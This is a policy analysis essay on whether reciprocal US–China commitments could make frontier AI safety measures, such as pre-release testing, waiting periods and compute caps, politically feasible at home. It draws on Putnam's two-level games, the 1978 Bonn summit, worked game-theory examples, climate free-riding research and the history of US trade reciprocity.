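# Reciprocal international commitments on frontier AI and their domestic political feasibility

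## The objection that a rival will not stop

A reciprocal commitment is an obligation that one state accepts on the condition that another accepts an equivalent one. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. For example, the United States and China could each promise to test, slow or cap their most powerful systems as long as the other does. American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most frontier models, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI follow some months behind.

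Interest in reciprocal commitments comes largely from domestic politics. Officials who decline to restrict their own AI developers often say that a rival would not restrict its own. If that is the real reason, a promise from abroad could allow a measure to pass that now lacks a majority at home. Reciprocal commitments differ from unilateral measures, such as the European Union's AI Act, which a state adopts whatever others do. They also differ from conditional pledges, which are public promises to act if named others act and require nothing of the state making them until then.

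### The measures in dispute

Most of the argument concerns five safety measures. Some apply to training, the long computation that produces a model, and others to deployment, which starts when the developer releases the model to customers.

- Testing before release binds deployment. Someone other than the developer measures what a finished model can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed mandatory third-party tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power ("compute"). The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could hasten the other three dangers.
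- Outside evaluators in companies bind neither stage by themselves, but they could watch both. Amodei wants them to have access much like an employee's, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.
- A power to block a release binds deployment. A public authority could stop or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. In a later version of Amodei's proposal the authority could also halt training and use inside the company.
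- A waiting period before a new model helps build the next one binds training, namely that of the successor. Customers could use the new model in the meantime. Amodei has 60 to 90 days in mind, which a regulator could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).
- A cap on training compute binds training, by setting a ceiling on the calculation that goes into any one model.

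The waiting period is a form of pacing, as is a cap set high enough to let work continue. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

### The objection

The competitiveness objection is that whoever accepts limits gives an advantage to a rival that does not. Its strong form concerns national security more than sales. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, start from the premise that technological dominance is a key part of American security. A country's lead, the time by which its best models are ahead of another's, is then a strategic asset, and every limit reduces it because a rival under no limit can use the time to catch up or pass. On this view, since the rival they fear is an authoritarian state, frontier AI would develop on Beijing's terms without becoming safer.

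McBride and Thierer also argue that a treaty would not solve the problem, because states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake and AI agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Inspectors can keep track of nuclear weapons because the components are scarce, expensive or bulky. To check an AI agreement, they would probably need deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant.

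The worry has a reasonable numerical basis. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. If only American companies observed a 90-day waiting period, and it stopped all work on the next model, it could use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. Some work would continue, so those figures are upper limits. A 90-day test before release would use up much less, because the developer can keep training the next model during the test. The objection is strongest against caps and waiting periods and weakest against testing.

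Vice President JD Vance raised this objection in 2025, when an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider pausing frontier development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because if America paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" (quoted in Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*).

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been less tentative than Vance, who left open that a Chinese pause might change his answer. Seth (2026) reports in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* that Bessent named this as the country's "biggest risk" on AI in June 2026. At an event in Washington on September 8, he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", including the defence budget, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’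 if China wins the AI race*. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes the bluntest version: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." Bessent's answer could change only if someone proved that prediction wrong.

The same reasoning appears in China. Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, said that China would never let any country dominate AI and that this is why it is pushing to lead.

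In May 2026 the objection delayed a US executive order on vetting powerful AI models. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). The draft had given the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. The version he signed on June 2 gave it 30 (Prairie Public, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly withholds any authority to create a mandatory licence (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

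The measure covered review before release and did not restrict training. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* pointed out that five large developers had also already agreed to submit models to government testers. The threat to the American lead was small, but the objection still led to the review window being cut by two-thirds. Trump did sign the order, though not because of any Chinese promise. Minds in Washington had changed because of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company limited its release. Fear of the technology can evidently advance a blocked measure part of the way without reciprocity.

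### The reply that deregulation does not buy security

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, rejects the objection's premise. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race. He leaves aside whether there is a race, accepts national security as the goal, and asks whether deregulation serves it. Deregulation can do so only if three assumptions hold.

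The first argument for racing is that a lead lasts. Abiri answers that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country gives up lasting protection for an advantage of months. The second argument is that rules slow innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules often help it by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment, and cites environmental standards for cars as the precedent. The third is that a country that races without safeguards ends up safer. Abiri expects the reverse. In the near term, hostile hackers and propagandists would get better tools. After that, more people would have access to biological weapons, and eventually states afraid of coming second would deploy systems that nobody can control.

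These answers vary in strength. A shrinking gap can support either side, since Bessent could say that one careless rule would lose a lead of a few months. On the second assumption, much of the research that Abiri cites concerns environmental regulation. It is relevant to testing and audits, where the burden is mostly paperwork and staffing, but hardly at all to a compute cap, which is meant to slow development. His third answer is the strongest because it concerns harms that a lead does not protect against. But those harms cross borders, and American restraint would not stop a Chinese laboratory from causing them, which is a reason to want China to accept limits too.

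Abiri concludes that the only way to win the AI race is not to take part. If he is right about a given measure, it is worth adopting without waiting for Beijing. If McBride and Thierer are right, waiting is useless because Beijing's promises are worthless. Reciprocal commitments matter for limits that are worth adopting only if the rival adopts them too, and whose observance can be checked.

### The claim under examination

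The claim is conditional. If the competitiveness objection is what blocks a measure, a matching duty on the rival should unblock it.

Two legislators might oppose a 60-day waiting period for different reasons. One thinks the added safety justifies the delay, but only if Chinese developers must wait too. A Chinese law with the same wait would remove her only objection. The other thinks the wait is pointless even if every country adopts it, so a Chinese law would not change his vote. Reciprocity can win over only the first kind of opponent. Political scientists would ask whether a deal with the waiting period falls inside the win-set, Robert Putnam's term for all the international agreements that would gain the necessary approval at home.

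The first legislator also has to believe that China keeps its law. That takes verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep their obligations. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse concede much of McBride and Thierer's point here. They accept that computations leave no physical traces, so an inspector in a data centre would struggle to tell permitted work from forbidden work. They propose attaching a secure processor to the AI chip to block any training run that exceeds an agreed size or continues before the model has passed its tests. They think this is feasible, though nobody has yet built it at scale.

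A third kind of opponent simply wants the United States to be ahead and does not fear that China will cheat. Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could talk to Beijing about AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). A month later he described his aim as a balance of innovation and safety that would "maintain our lead" (Semafor, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). A mutual slowdown that preserved the gap might satisfy someone who wants to maintain a lead, but it would disappoint someone who wants to lengthen it, even if China complied fully.

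Abiri also argues that the objection is a cover for other interests, since companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. There is some evidence for this. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump changed his mind in May after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. But people with money at stake may still be right about China, and a president may sincerely believe what they tell him.

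OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. In March 2025 the company warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. In June 2026 it called for mandatory testing in the United States, although the American and Chinese governments had not yet agreed on common limits. The Decoder suspects a mixture of real concern and business interest, since compulsory reviews suit large, rich companies and could keep cheap Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) out of the American market. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump and his allies call the warnings of people who want a slowdown overblown or self-serving.

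If the objection is sincere, opposition should shrink once the rival accepts a duty that others can check. If it is a cover, the same opponents will raise other objections. One is already in use. McBride and Thierer also argue that global limits on AI could restrict speech protected by the First Amendment, a concern that a promise from Beijing would not address. Speeches cannot show whether the objection is sincere, because sincere and insincere opponents make the same argument. A real offer from the rival would come closer to showing this. For voters, so would polls that vary what respondents are told the other country does.

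### Kinds of reciprocity

What counts as a "matching" duty depends on the kind of reciprocity. Robert Keohane drew the standard distinction in *Reciprocity in International Relations* (1986). In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange things of equivalent value in a definite sequence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes an example, the channel through which Washington and Beijing have agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents. In diffuse reciprocity, the equivalence is looser, the partner may be a whole group, and each party follows a general standard of conduct, trusting that the others will do so over time. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release, which is closer to diffuse reciprocity because neither would count the other's contributions one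 by one. A legislator who worries about the lead will probably insist on specific reciprocity, because she wants to see what her country receives for what it gives.

Reciprocity can also be intrinsic or extrinsic. Under intrinsic reciprocity, a state matches the other's restraint in kind and drops its own if the other does. Washington, for example, would keep a waiting period only as long as Beijing kept one. The drawback is that America could punish a Chinese breach only by giving up a safety measure it wanted. Extrinsic reciprocity avoids this by using a different field, such as trade, to reward or punish the other state's conduct. For example, Washington could offer to relax its limits on chip sales to China in return for compulsory testing of Chinese models. A non-party penalty builds such pressure into the treaty itself through a rule that penalizes states for staying outside, such as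 a ban on trade with non-members.

Reciprocal duties may be identical or merely equivalent. Two countries that cap training runs at the same amount of compute have identical duties, but the burden may be far from equal, because a cap constrains only companies that would otherwise exceed it. Under equivalent duties, the United States might cap its largest training runs while China withheld its strongest open-weight models. That could suit both countries better, but it is harder to defend at home, because somebody has to judge what each concession is worth, and opponents can always say that their own side gave up too much.

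## How a matching promise abroad can change a vote at home

An American legislature can restrain American AI companies but not Chinese ones. Chinese restraint has to be negotiated, and if it is, legislators who rejected a bill restraining only American companies can vote on restraints that China has promised to match. Some may then vote yes without having changed their minds about AI, safety or China.

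Political scientists study such votes as part of a two-level game, an idea that Putnam introduced in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988).

### Bargaining abroad and approval at home

In a two-level game, a head of government negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, ministries, interest groups and their own advisers at another. A deal struck abroad takes effect only if enough of the people at the domestic table accept it. Putnam calls this acceptance ratification, whether or not anyone formally votes. In Putnam's sense, trade unions that refuse to cooperate with an austerity plan have failed to ratify it. Ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. By the same reasoning, a Chinese leader has to satisfy ministries, companies and generals.

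An agreement is inside a country's win-set if its legislature would approve it in a yes-or-no vote. Amending the text would restart the negotiations, so each legislator compares the deal with having no deal, not with the law she would have written herself. Two countries can agree only where their win-sets overlap.

Putnam expects a large, self-sufficient country such as the United States to have a smaller win-set than a small trading nation, because people who would lose little if the talks failed are hard to win over. A serious accident with an AI system would probably enlarge a country's win-set by making the lack of a deal look more dangerous. A two-thirds voting requirement shrinks the win-set, and strict party discipline enlarges it. Leaders can also buy votes, as Jimmy Carter's White House tried to do when it offered wavering senators public works projects to get the Panama Canal Treaty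 through. Such a payment helps only if it moves a swing voter, so a foreign concession worth billions to the country does nothing for ratification if it pleases only people who already agreed.

A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can say that he would love to accept but could never get the deal past his legislature. Leaders therefore have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, and even to stir it up. Putnam warns that opposition stirred up this way is hard to reverse. A leader who talks about a "missile gap" to look firm abroad may harden opinion so much that a later compromise fails. Bessent's remark that China won't pause carries the same risk, because legislators who believe him will be harder to win over if Beijing ever offers a deal.

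In voluntary defection, a government breaks its promise because it gains by cheating. In involuntary defection, a leader means to keep the promise but cannot get it approved at home. For example, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. The American debate about AI treaties is nearly all about whether China would cheat, but China has as much reason to ask whether a president can get Congress to approve a treaty.

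A leader can also block an agreement that the public and legislature would accept. Putnam cites evidence that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France could accept. Woodrow Wilson refused to consent to them, and the treaty failed. A matching promise from Beijing would likewise achieve nothing if the president preferred to race China on AI.

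### The Bonn summit of 1978

Putnam's main case concerns economic growth and oil. The first oil shock had left the Western economies weak, and the Carter administration wanted West Germany and Japan to spend more and pull the others along, like locomotives. The Germans and Japanese answered that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. A German Finance Ministry official complained of "a shocking lack of understanding of our economic realities", according to Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure*. The Europeans, in turn, objected to American oil imports, which cost about $40 billion a year according to a July 1978 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

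Seven leaders met in Bonn that month and agreed on a package. Its three central promises were very different, but in each country somebody powerful already wanted what the other governments were asking for.

| Country | Promise | Who already wanted it | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | Extra government stimulus of up to 1 percent of national output | Officials in the Chancellor's Office and Economics Ministry, Social Democrats, trade unions | Finance Ministry, Free Democrats, business and banks, especially the heads of the central bank |
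| Japan | New efforts to reach 7 percent growth | Business interests, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency, some politicians in the ruling party | Ministry of Finance |
| United States | An end to price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980 | Senior economic officials in the administration | Carter's closest political aides, opponents in Congress |

German supporters of stimulus had argued for it privately since early 1978, with the 1980 elections in mind, but had little hope of beating the central bank and the Finance Ministry. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public to the end. In Putnam's account, he let himself be pushed into a policy he privately favoured and might not have been able to enact otherwise.

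In Japan, supporters of stimulus used American pressure as one of their main arguments against the Ministry of Finance. An insider at that ministry attributed 70 percent of the result to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while an official at the trade ministry guessed half and half.

The Americans sometimes asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil, but Congress went on blocking decontrol after the summit. In April 1979 Carter decided to lift the controls gradually by administrative action, which would bring American prices up to world levels by October 1981, some months later than he had promised. Supporters and opponents of decontrol both told researchers that the Bonn pledge had been central to the argument inside the administration. In the American case, the foreign promises helped persuade a president who could act without Congress, but they did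 not change a vote in the legislature.

Putnam calls this mechanism synergistic linkage. Suppose that some opponents of higher oil prices would accept them in return for more jobs in export industries. Congress cannot make the German economy grow faster to create those jobs. But a president who secures faster German growth at a summit can offer the exchange at home, and a majority against lifting oil price controls may become a majority in favor. The deal adds an option without changing anyone's preferences. A Chinese waiting period would work the same way on an American legislator who would accept a delay if China shared it.

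Leaders also have to be able to present a promise at home. The State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* record the final bargaining. Schmidt offered half to one percent of national output, with one percent equal to 13 billion marks, and Carter asked him for the most exciting figure he was willing to name. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda did not want Japan's 7 percent target in print because the Japanese might feel singled out, although he told his colleagues they could quote him on it. He eventually said he could accept a promise of 1.5 points more than the previous year's growth, which had been about 5.5 percent, so the target was practically the same.

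Germany and Japan carried out their side of the 1978 Bonn agreement more than six months before Carter decided to decontrol oil prices, and nearly two years before his decision took effect. Nothing in the agreement stopped him from accepting their concessions and then breaking his promise. Putnam thought he kept it because breaking it would have done too much political and diplomatic damage. It seems unlikely that Washington or Beijing would go first on frontier AI under those terms.

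### Doubts about Bonn

Some of the people involved remembered less of a bargain. Michael Blumenthal, Carter's Treasury secretary, wrote in Fischer, Blumenthal and colleagues' *Macroeconomic Policy* (1988) that the governments already wanted to do most of what they decided at Bonn. He thought it unrealistic to see summits as a true bargaining forum, though they helped leaders bring their own constituencies along. Schmidt agreed that leaders sometimes used one another to take steps that opponents at home had blocked. Charles Schultze, Carter's chief economic adviser, came closer to Putnam, saying that a concession from abroad can tip the balance when a government is fairly evenly split.

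The declaration that the G7, the group of seven large market economies, issued at Bonn gives Blumenthal some support, because it included steps that governments had already taken. Britain listed a stimulus it had recently given, and the United States listed, among its steps against inflation, a $10 billion reduction that Carter had already made in his planned tax cuts. According to *The EC at the Economic Summits*, leaders of the European Community met in Bremen ten days before Bonn and prepared their own growth package, some of which went word for word into the Bonn text. Pressure on Germany came from its neighbours as well as from Washington, so the American promise on oil may have contributed less than a simple exchange of stimulus for decontrol would suggest.

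Putnam himself thinks that Schmidt wanted the stimulus, so his view is close to Blumenthal's. The remaining dispute is whether the leaders needed real concessions from one another or just an international occasion. If an occasion is enough, a joint statement by two presidents could give political cover to officials who already favour AI testing. If the concession has to be real, China must do something that American opponents value. Answering the competitiveness objection requires a real concession, because a joint statement alone would not reassure a legislator who fears Chinese models.

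A second oil shock and higher inflation followed the package, and many people came to regard it as a mistake. Fischer and colleagues note that German policymakers cited it in 1986 when they argued against another such exchange. An AI agreement that went badly could similarly reduce the win-set for later ones.

Bonn is an imperfect model for AI in two respects. First, the German central bankers resisted stimulus because they feared inflation, not because a rival would refuse to do the same. The summit is therefore good evidence that a foreign concession can break a deadlock at home, but weaker evidence that a matching duty removes the objection that a rival will not act. Second, the participants were allies. Putnam found that foreign pressure often "reverberates", meaning that it persuades undecided people and encourages a domestic minority. He expected this to happen less in military matters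 than in economic ones, and thought a backlash more likely when the pressure comes from an adversary. A Chinese demand that American laboratories slow down might well strengthen the people who want them to speed up, but a Chinese law that slowed Chinese laboratories would probably not have that effect.

### A worked example

A made-up legislature of 100 members has to decide on a 60-day waiting period. The numbers, also made up, measure how much a member cares about each effect, and having neither a law nor an agreement counts as 0.

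One kind of member worries about the rival. She values her own country's restraint at 3 and the rival's restraint at another 3. Compliance costs 2. If her country restrains itself and the rival does not, it loses 4 to the rival. An agreement also needs verification, which costs 1. Her possible results are:

- acting alone: 3 − 2 − 4 = −3
- an agreement that both countries keep: 3 + 3 − 2 − 1 = +3
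- an agreement that the rival breaks: 3 − 2 − 4 − 1 = −4

Let p be the probability that the rival cheats. The agreement is then worth 3(1 − p) − 4p to her, or 3 − 7p. She votes yes only if p is below 3/7, about 43 percent, so she can support the deal even if she thinks cheating is quite likely. If she is as certain as McBride and Thierer that the rival will cheat, no wording of the agreement will persuade her.

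Stricter verification is not always better. If stricter inspections impose a burden of 2 instead of 1, the agreement is worth 2 − 7p, so they are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of cheating by more than one-seventh, or about 14 percentage points. Detecting cheating quickly can matter as much as detecting it reliably. If her country learns of the cheating early enough to lose 2 to the rival instead of 4, the agreement is worth 3 − 5p, and she can accept a chance of cheating of up to 60 percent.

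Her vote also depends on the measure. A test before release might set her country back only half a point against the rival, and she would then support it without any agreement, since 3 − 2 − 0.5 is above zero. An alarming new model could have the same effect. If it raised the value she puts on her own country's restraint from 3 to 7, acting alone would be worth +1. Something similar happened in Washington in 2026, when alarm about Mythos Preview helped get a weakened order on model reviews signed without a Chinese promise.

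In this example, the other members fall into four groups. Forty favour acting alone because they do not believe the country would lose anything to the rival by doing so. Twenty-five have the worry about the rival just described. Another 20 put the burden of compliance at 8 rather than 2, perhaps because the affected companies are in their districts. The last 15 share the worry about the rival, but they also assign a value of 5 to keeping the country's lead, which they expect a common limit to end.

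| Members | Value of acting alone | Value of an agreement that both keep |
|---|---|---|
| 40 who favour acting alone | +1 | +3 |
| 25 worried about the rival | −3 | +3 |
| 20 with high compliance costs | −9 | −3 |
| 15 who want to keep the lead | −8 | −2 |

A unilateral bill gets 40 votes and fails. A credible agreement adds only the 25 members who worry about the rival, for a total of 65. That is enough to pass an ordinary statute, which would pass even if just 11 of the 25 believed that the risk of cheating was low enough. But a treaty in the US Senate needs a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes, so the same agreement with the same supporters would pass as a statute and fail as a treaty.

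The easiest extra votes to win are among the 15 members who want to keep the lead. Each of them needs something worth more than 2 points, while a member with high compliance costs needs more than 3. Money for a domestic project might be enough. Softer terms might also work. If the agreement took away less than 3 points' worth of the lead, all 15 would support it and the treaty would have 80 votes. But China has to ratify the same text. Terms that preserve an American lead enlarge the American win-set and probably shrink the Chinese one, so China may never sign an agreement that passes easily in the United States.

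### Why the rival might keep its word

So far p has been a number that legislators guess. It should depend on what the rival gains by cheating, and game theorists use that gain to distinguish several situations.

This example assumes two governments with the same values as the worried legislator and, for simplicity, leaves out the cost of verification. If both restrain themselves, each gets 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. If both race, each gets 0. A government that restrains itself alone gets −3. A government that races while the other restrains itself gets 3 from the other's restraint and may also gain a strategic advantage. That advantage is large in a prisoner's dilemma but small or absent in an assurance game, for instance because a lead won with unsafe systems endangers the winner too. The table assumes an advantage of 4 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0 for the assurance game. Its last row describes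 a government that also values its lead at 5 and expects restraint to end it.

| Situation | Both restrain | Only the rival restrains | Both race | Only this country restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 7 | 0 | −3 |
| Assurance game | 4 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| This country prefers the race | −1 | 7 | 0 | −8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each government does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A bare promise from Beijing should therefore change no votes in Washington. A legislator should assume Beijing will cheat as long as a government gets 7 by racing while the other holds back, but only 4 if both hold back. A penalty greater than 3 would remove that temptation if the cheater expected to be caught, so verification is useful here mainly because it makes a penalty possible.

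In the assurance game, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, but both may race anyway because they distrust each other. A government scores 4 if both sides hold back, −3 if only it holds back, 3 if only it races, and 0 if both race. It should therefore hold back if it is more than 75 percent sure that the other side will. Promises, visits and shared test results can help a great deal here, because each side is looking for a reason to trust the other.

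If a country prefers the race to mutual restraint, a matching promise from its rival cannot change its decision, even if it is certain the rival would comply. The rival would have to add something from a different field, such as trade, worth more than 1 in this example, or accept terms that protect the country's lead. Members of a legislature may disagree about which of these situations describes the rivalry, which is one reason the same Chinese offer can look generous to some and pointless to others.

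The true situation may also depend on facts nobody knows yet. Smyrniotis (2022), in *Coordinating Climate Action Under Uncertainty*, models two countries that are unsure how much effort a damaged environment needs. If one country's effort is enough, each is tempted to leave the work to the other, but if the problem takes both, each has more reason to act when the other does. For AI, the corresponding unknown is whether a single reckless developer, anywhere, could cause a disaster. If so, American restraint alone would add little safety, and Chinese restraint would matter much more to American legislators than if each country mainly endangered itself.

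### Are the opponents really worried about the rival?

All of this assumes that opponents care what the other country does. Political scientists long took this for granted in climate policy. Every country benefits from a stable climate whether or not it cuts its own emissions, so each is tempted to free-ride by leaving the cuts to others. On this view, governments hold back because they fear that others will free-ride on them.

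*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018; final version 2020) rejects this diagnosis and argues that climate policy is a distributive conflict within each country, between the people who would lose from it and those who would gain. On this account, strong coal and oil interests keep a government from doing much, whatever other governments do, and a government where those interests are weak acts without waiting for others.

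Aklin and Mildenberger tested the free-riding view with quantitative data, archives and interviews with political elites. The view predicts that countries would match each other's efforts and each other's inaction, and that they would do little until a treaty restrained free-riders. Aklin and Mildenberger found that the record of climate policy supported neither prediction, and that the evidence for the free-riding model was weak compared with its influence. *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*, published by BloombergQuint, presented the finding as meaning that, if they are right, diplomats have spent three decades worrying too much about cheats. The obvious evidence on the other side is the Kyoto Protocol, which American senators opposed because it exempted developing countries such as China.

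Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of collective action imply neither prediction, so the tests cannot count against those models. In the numbers above, a country that values its own cuts at 3 and pays 2 for them will make them without a treaty, provided it loses nothing to a rival. It free-rides by stopping there, even though further cuts would be worth their cost to the world as a whole. A free-rider also does not match other countries' efforts, and may well do less if others do more. Governments that act alone and do not reciprocate are therefore compatible with the theory that Aklin and Mildenberger reject.

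This is a strong objection to their test, but it does not establish that fear of free-riding blocks climate laws. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the other side still lacked evidence. Some has since appeared in Banihashemi and Barfuss (2026), who fitted ten versions of simple games to historical carbon dioxide emissions. They found that a free-riding problem explains the emissions better than a coordination problem, or assurance game, in which countries would gladly act together if they could trust each other to do so. This weakens the hope that climate politics is an assurance game, but it is less relevant to the dispute with Aklin and Mildenberger, because a country's total emissions do not show why its legislators voted as they did.

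Climate suits Aklin and Mildenberger's argument better than AI would. A country that cuts its emissions alone may lose some factories to its competitors, but a country that restricts frontier AI alone could also fall behind them in cyberwarfare. In the worked example, the 4 points that a country loses by acting alone come largely from security concerns, and the loss would be much smaller for most climate measures. Legislators could therefore reasonably ignore China's policy on coal and still care about its policy on frontier AI.

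The two views imply different outcomes for an American bill. If the obstacle is fear of China, a verifiable Chinese commitment should win many votes for caps and waiting periods, but hardly any for outside audits. If the obstacle is a conflict over who pays, a Chinese promise will change few votes, and opposition will follow the costs to particular companies and districts whatever Beijing does. Exemptions, compensation or a shift in power among domestic groups would then help more than a treaty, and some limits would pass without a foreign partner.

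Existing events seldom show whether politicians who cite a foreign rival mean it or are protecting somebody from the cost. Trump's postponement of his executive order in May 2026, for example, is consistent with both explanations. The vote in the hypothetical legislature would distinguish them. With a credible Chinese commitment, the bill gets 65 votes if the 25 members who cite the rival mean it, but fails if 15 or more of them were really protecting somebody from the cost.

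## Trade, bank capital and bribery: how firms came to back common rules

Three times in the twentieth century, the US government dealt with business opposition to a measure by getting other countries to adopt something similar. The measures were lower tariffs, higher capital requirements for banks and a ban on bribing foreign officials. On tariffs, foreign concessions brought in companies that had had little reason to take part. On bank capital and bribery, companies complained about foreign rivals, and the government tried to bind those rivals to similar rules.

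### Tariffs and the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act

Before 1934, Congress set American tariffs item by item. The Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930 altered duties on more than 20,000 goods, and the Senate alone made 1,253 amendments to the bill, according to *The Magic Bullet* (Hiscox 1999). This process suited manufacturers who competed with imports. A shoe factory owner and his congressman both know which duty protects the factory, while everyone who buys shoes pays a little of the cost. Exporters want lower tariffs in general, because their materials become cheaper and foreign governments have less reason to retaliate, but a tractor maker gains too little from a lower duty on shoes to fight for it.

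The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934 gave the tractor maker a reason to push for lower American duties. It allowed the president, for three years, to change duties by up to 50 percent in agreements with countries that made concessions in return. A lower American duty on shoes might come with a lower French duty on tractors. The United States had used reciprocity before, but mainly by threatening to discriminate against other countries' goods, as Haggard notes in *The institutional foundations of hegemony* (1988).

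The act also changed what Congress voted on. Members decided once, by simple majority, whether the president should have the authority. His agreements then took effect without another vote, so members could not trade support for a duty on shoes for support for a duty on sugar. A treaty with each partner would have needed two-thirds of the Senate. Under a later version, known as fast track, Congress votes yes or no on the finished agreement and cannot amend it, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank.

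Bailey, Goldstein and Weingast, in *The Institutional Roots of American Trade Policy* (1997), use a simple model to show why a legislature might accept a reciprocal tariff cut that it would reject on its own. To use made-up numbers, suppose the member with the deciding vote would like a tariff of 40 percent and the present tariff is 50 percent. She will accept a unilateral cut to as low as 30 percent, which is as far from her ideal as 50. If another country cuts its tariff too, and the gain to exporters in her district makes up for another ten points, she will accept 20 percent, even though she still favours protection. The logic is the same as in the two-level game.

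Bailey and colleagues also argue that the system sustained itself because growing trade gave exporters more political weight and industries that competed with imports less. They found that in House votes in 1953 and 1962, members whose districts depended more on exports were more likely to support freer trade. In a 1997 study of twelve trade bills from before and after the act, Michael Gilligan found that exporters influenced votes more strongly afterwards.

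Hiscox accepts Gilligan's finding but doubts that reciprocity explains why the 1934 act passed or survived. Of the 225 House members who voted on both Smoot-Hawley and the 1934 act, only nine moved towards freer trade. The Democrats had won huge majorities in 1932 and passed the act almost without Republican help. The House votes below show how slowly Republicans came to support the act. The counts include absent members who had declared a position.

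| Year | Democrats, for and against | Republicans, for and against |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 279–12 | 4–111 |
| 1940 | 212–20 | 5–146 |
| 1943 | 195–11 | 145–52 |
| 1945 | 205–12 | 33–140 |
| 1948 | 16–142 | 218–5 |
| 1955 | 190–38 | 113–80 |
| 1974 | 115–124 | 163–19 |

The 1948 vote looks odd because Republicans, who then controlled Congress, renewed the authority for only one year and barred any tariff cut that threatened serious injury to a domestic industry. Most Democrats opposed that version. Republicans had promised in 1936 and 1940 to repeal the whole programme, but they kept the programme when they had the chance to end it.

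Hiscox credits the Second World War. It ruined many of the foreign factories that had competed with American ones, so even textile and shoe companies enjoyed an export boom and had little to fear from imports. Over a longer period, the Republicans also gained voters in the South and West, where exporting industries were important. Industries that competed with imports lobbied harder and often won quotas, rather than fading away as the self-sustaining account requires. By 1939, limits on quantity already covered a quarter of the imports subject to duty.

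Even the fall in tariffs owed less to policy than it appears. Many duties were fixed sums per item, so they shrank as a share of the price when prices rose. The economist Douglas Irwin calculated that higher import prices caused more than three-quarters of the measured decline between 1934 and 1967, and that policy changes caused the rest.

Irwin's own work with Randall Kroszner gives reciprocity a larger role than Hiscox does. In *Interests, Institutions, and Ideology in Securing Policy Change*, Irwin and Kroszner (1999) found that Republicans had become more responsive to exporters, with little sign that their beliefs about trade had changed. This shift required both the new export opportunities and the act, which had given exporters more influence as lobbyists. This account seems the most plausible. The war explains why so many companies suddenly had something to sell abroad, but under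 the old rules those companies would have had no direct stake in the American tariff.

Reciprocity may also have mattered in 1934, though more to the Democrats than to their opponents. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state and a lifelong free trader, had reluctantly concluded that America could not cut tariffs alone during a depression, and he regarded agreements with other countries as "the next best method". Foreign concessions thus made it possible to propose a measure that already had a friendly majority. They helped win over the Democrats' opponents only after more than a decade and a world war.

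Exporters gained from the bargain, and industries that competed with imports lost, though less than they might have. Francis Sayre, who helped to design the programme, recalled that officials looked for duties they could lower without substantial injury to American producers. Exporters also helped to sustain the bargain, because if Congress had withdrawn American concessions, foreign governments could have withdrawn theirs, and companies in many districts would have lost customers.

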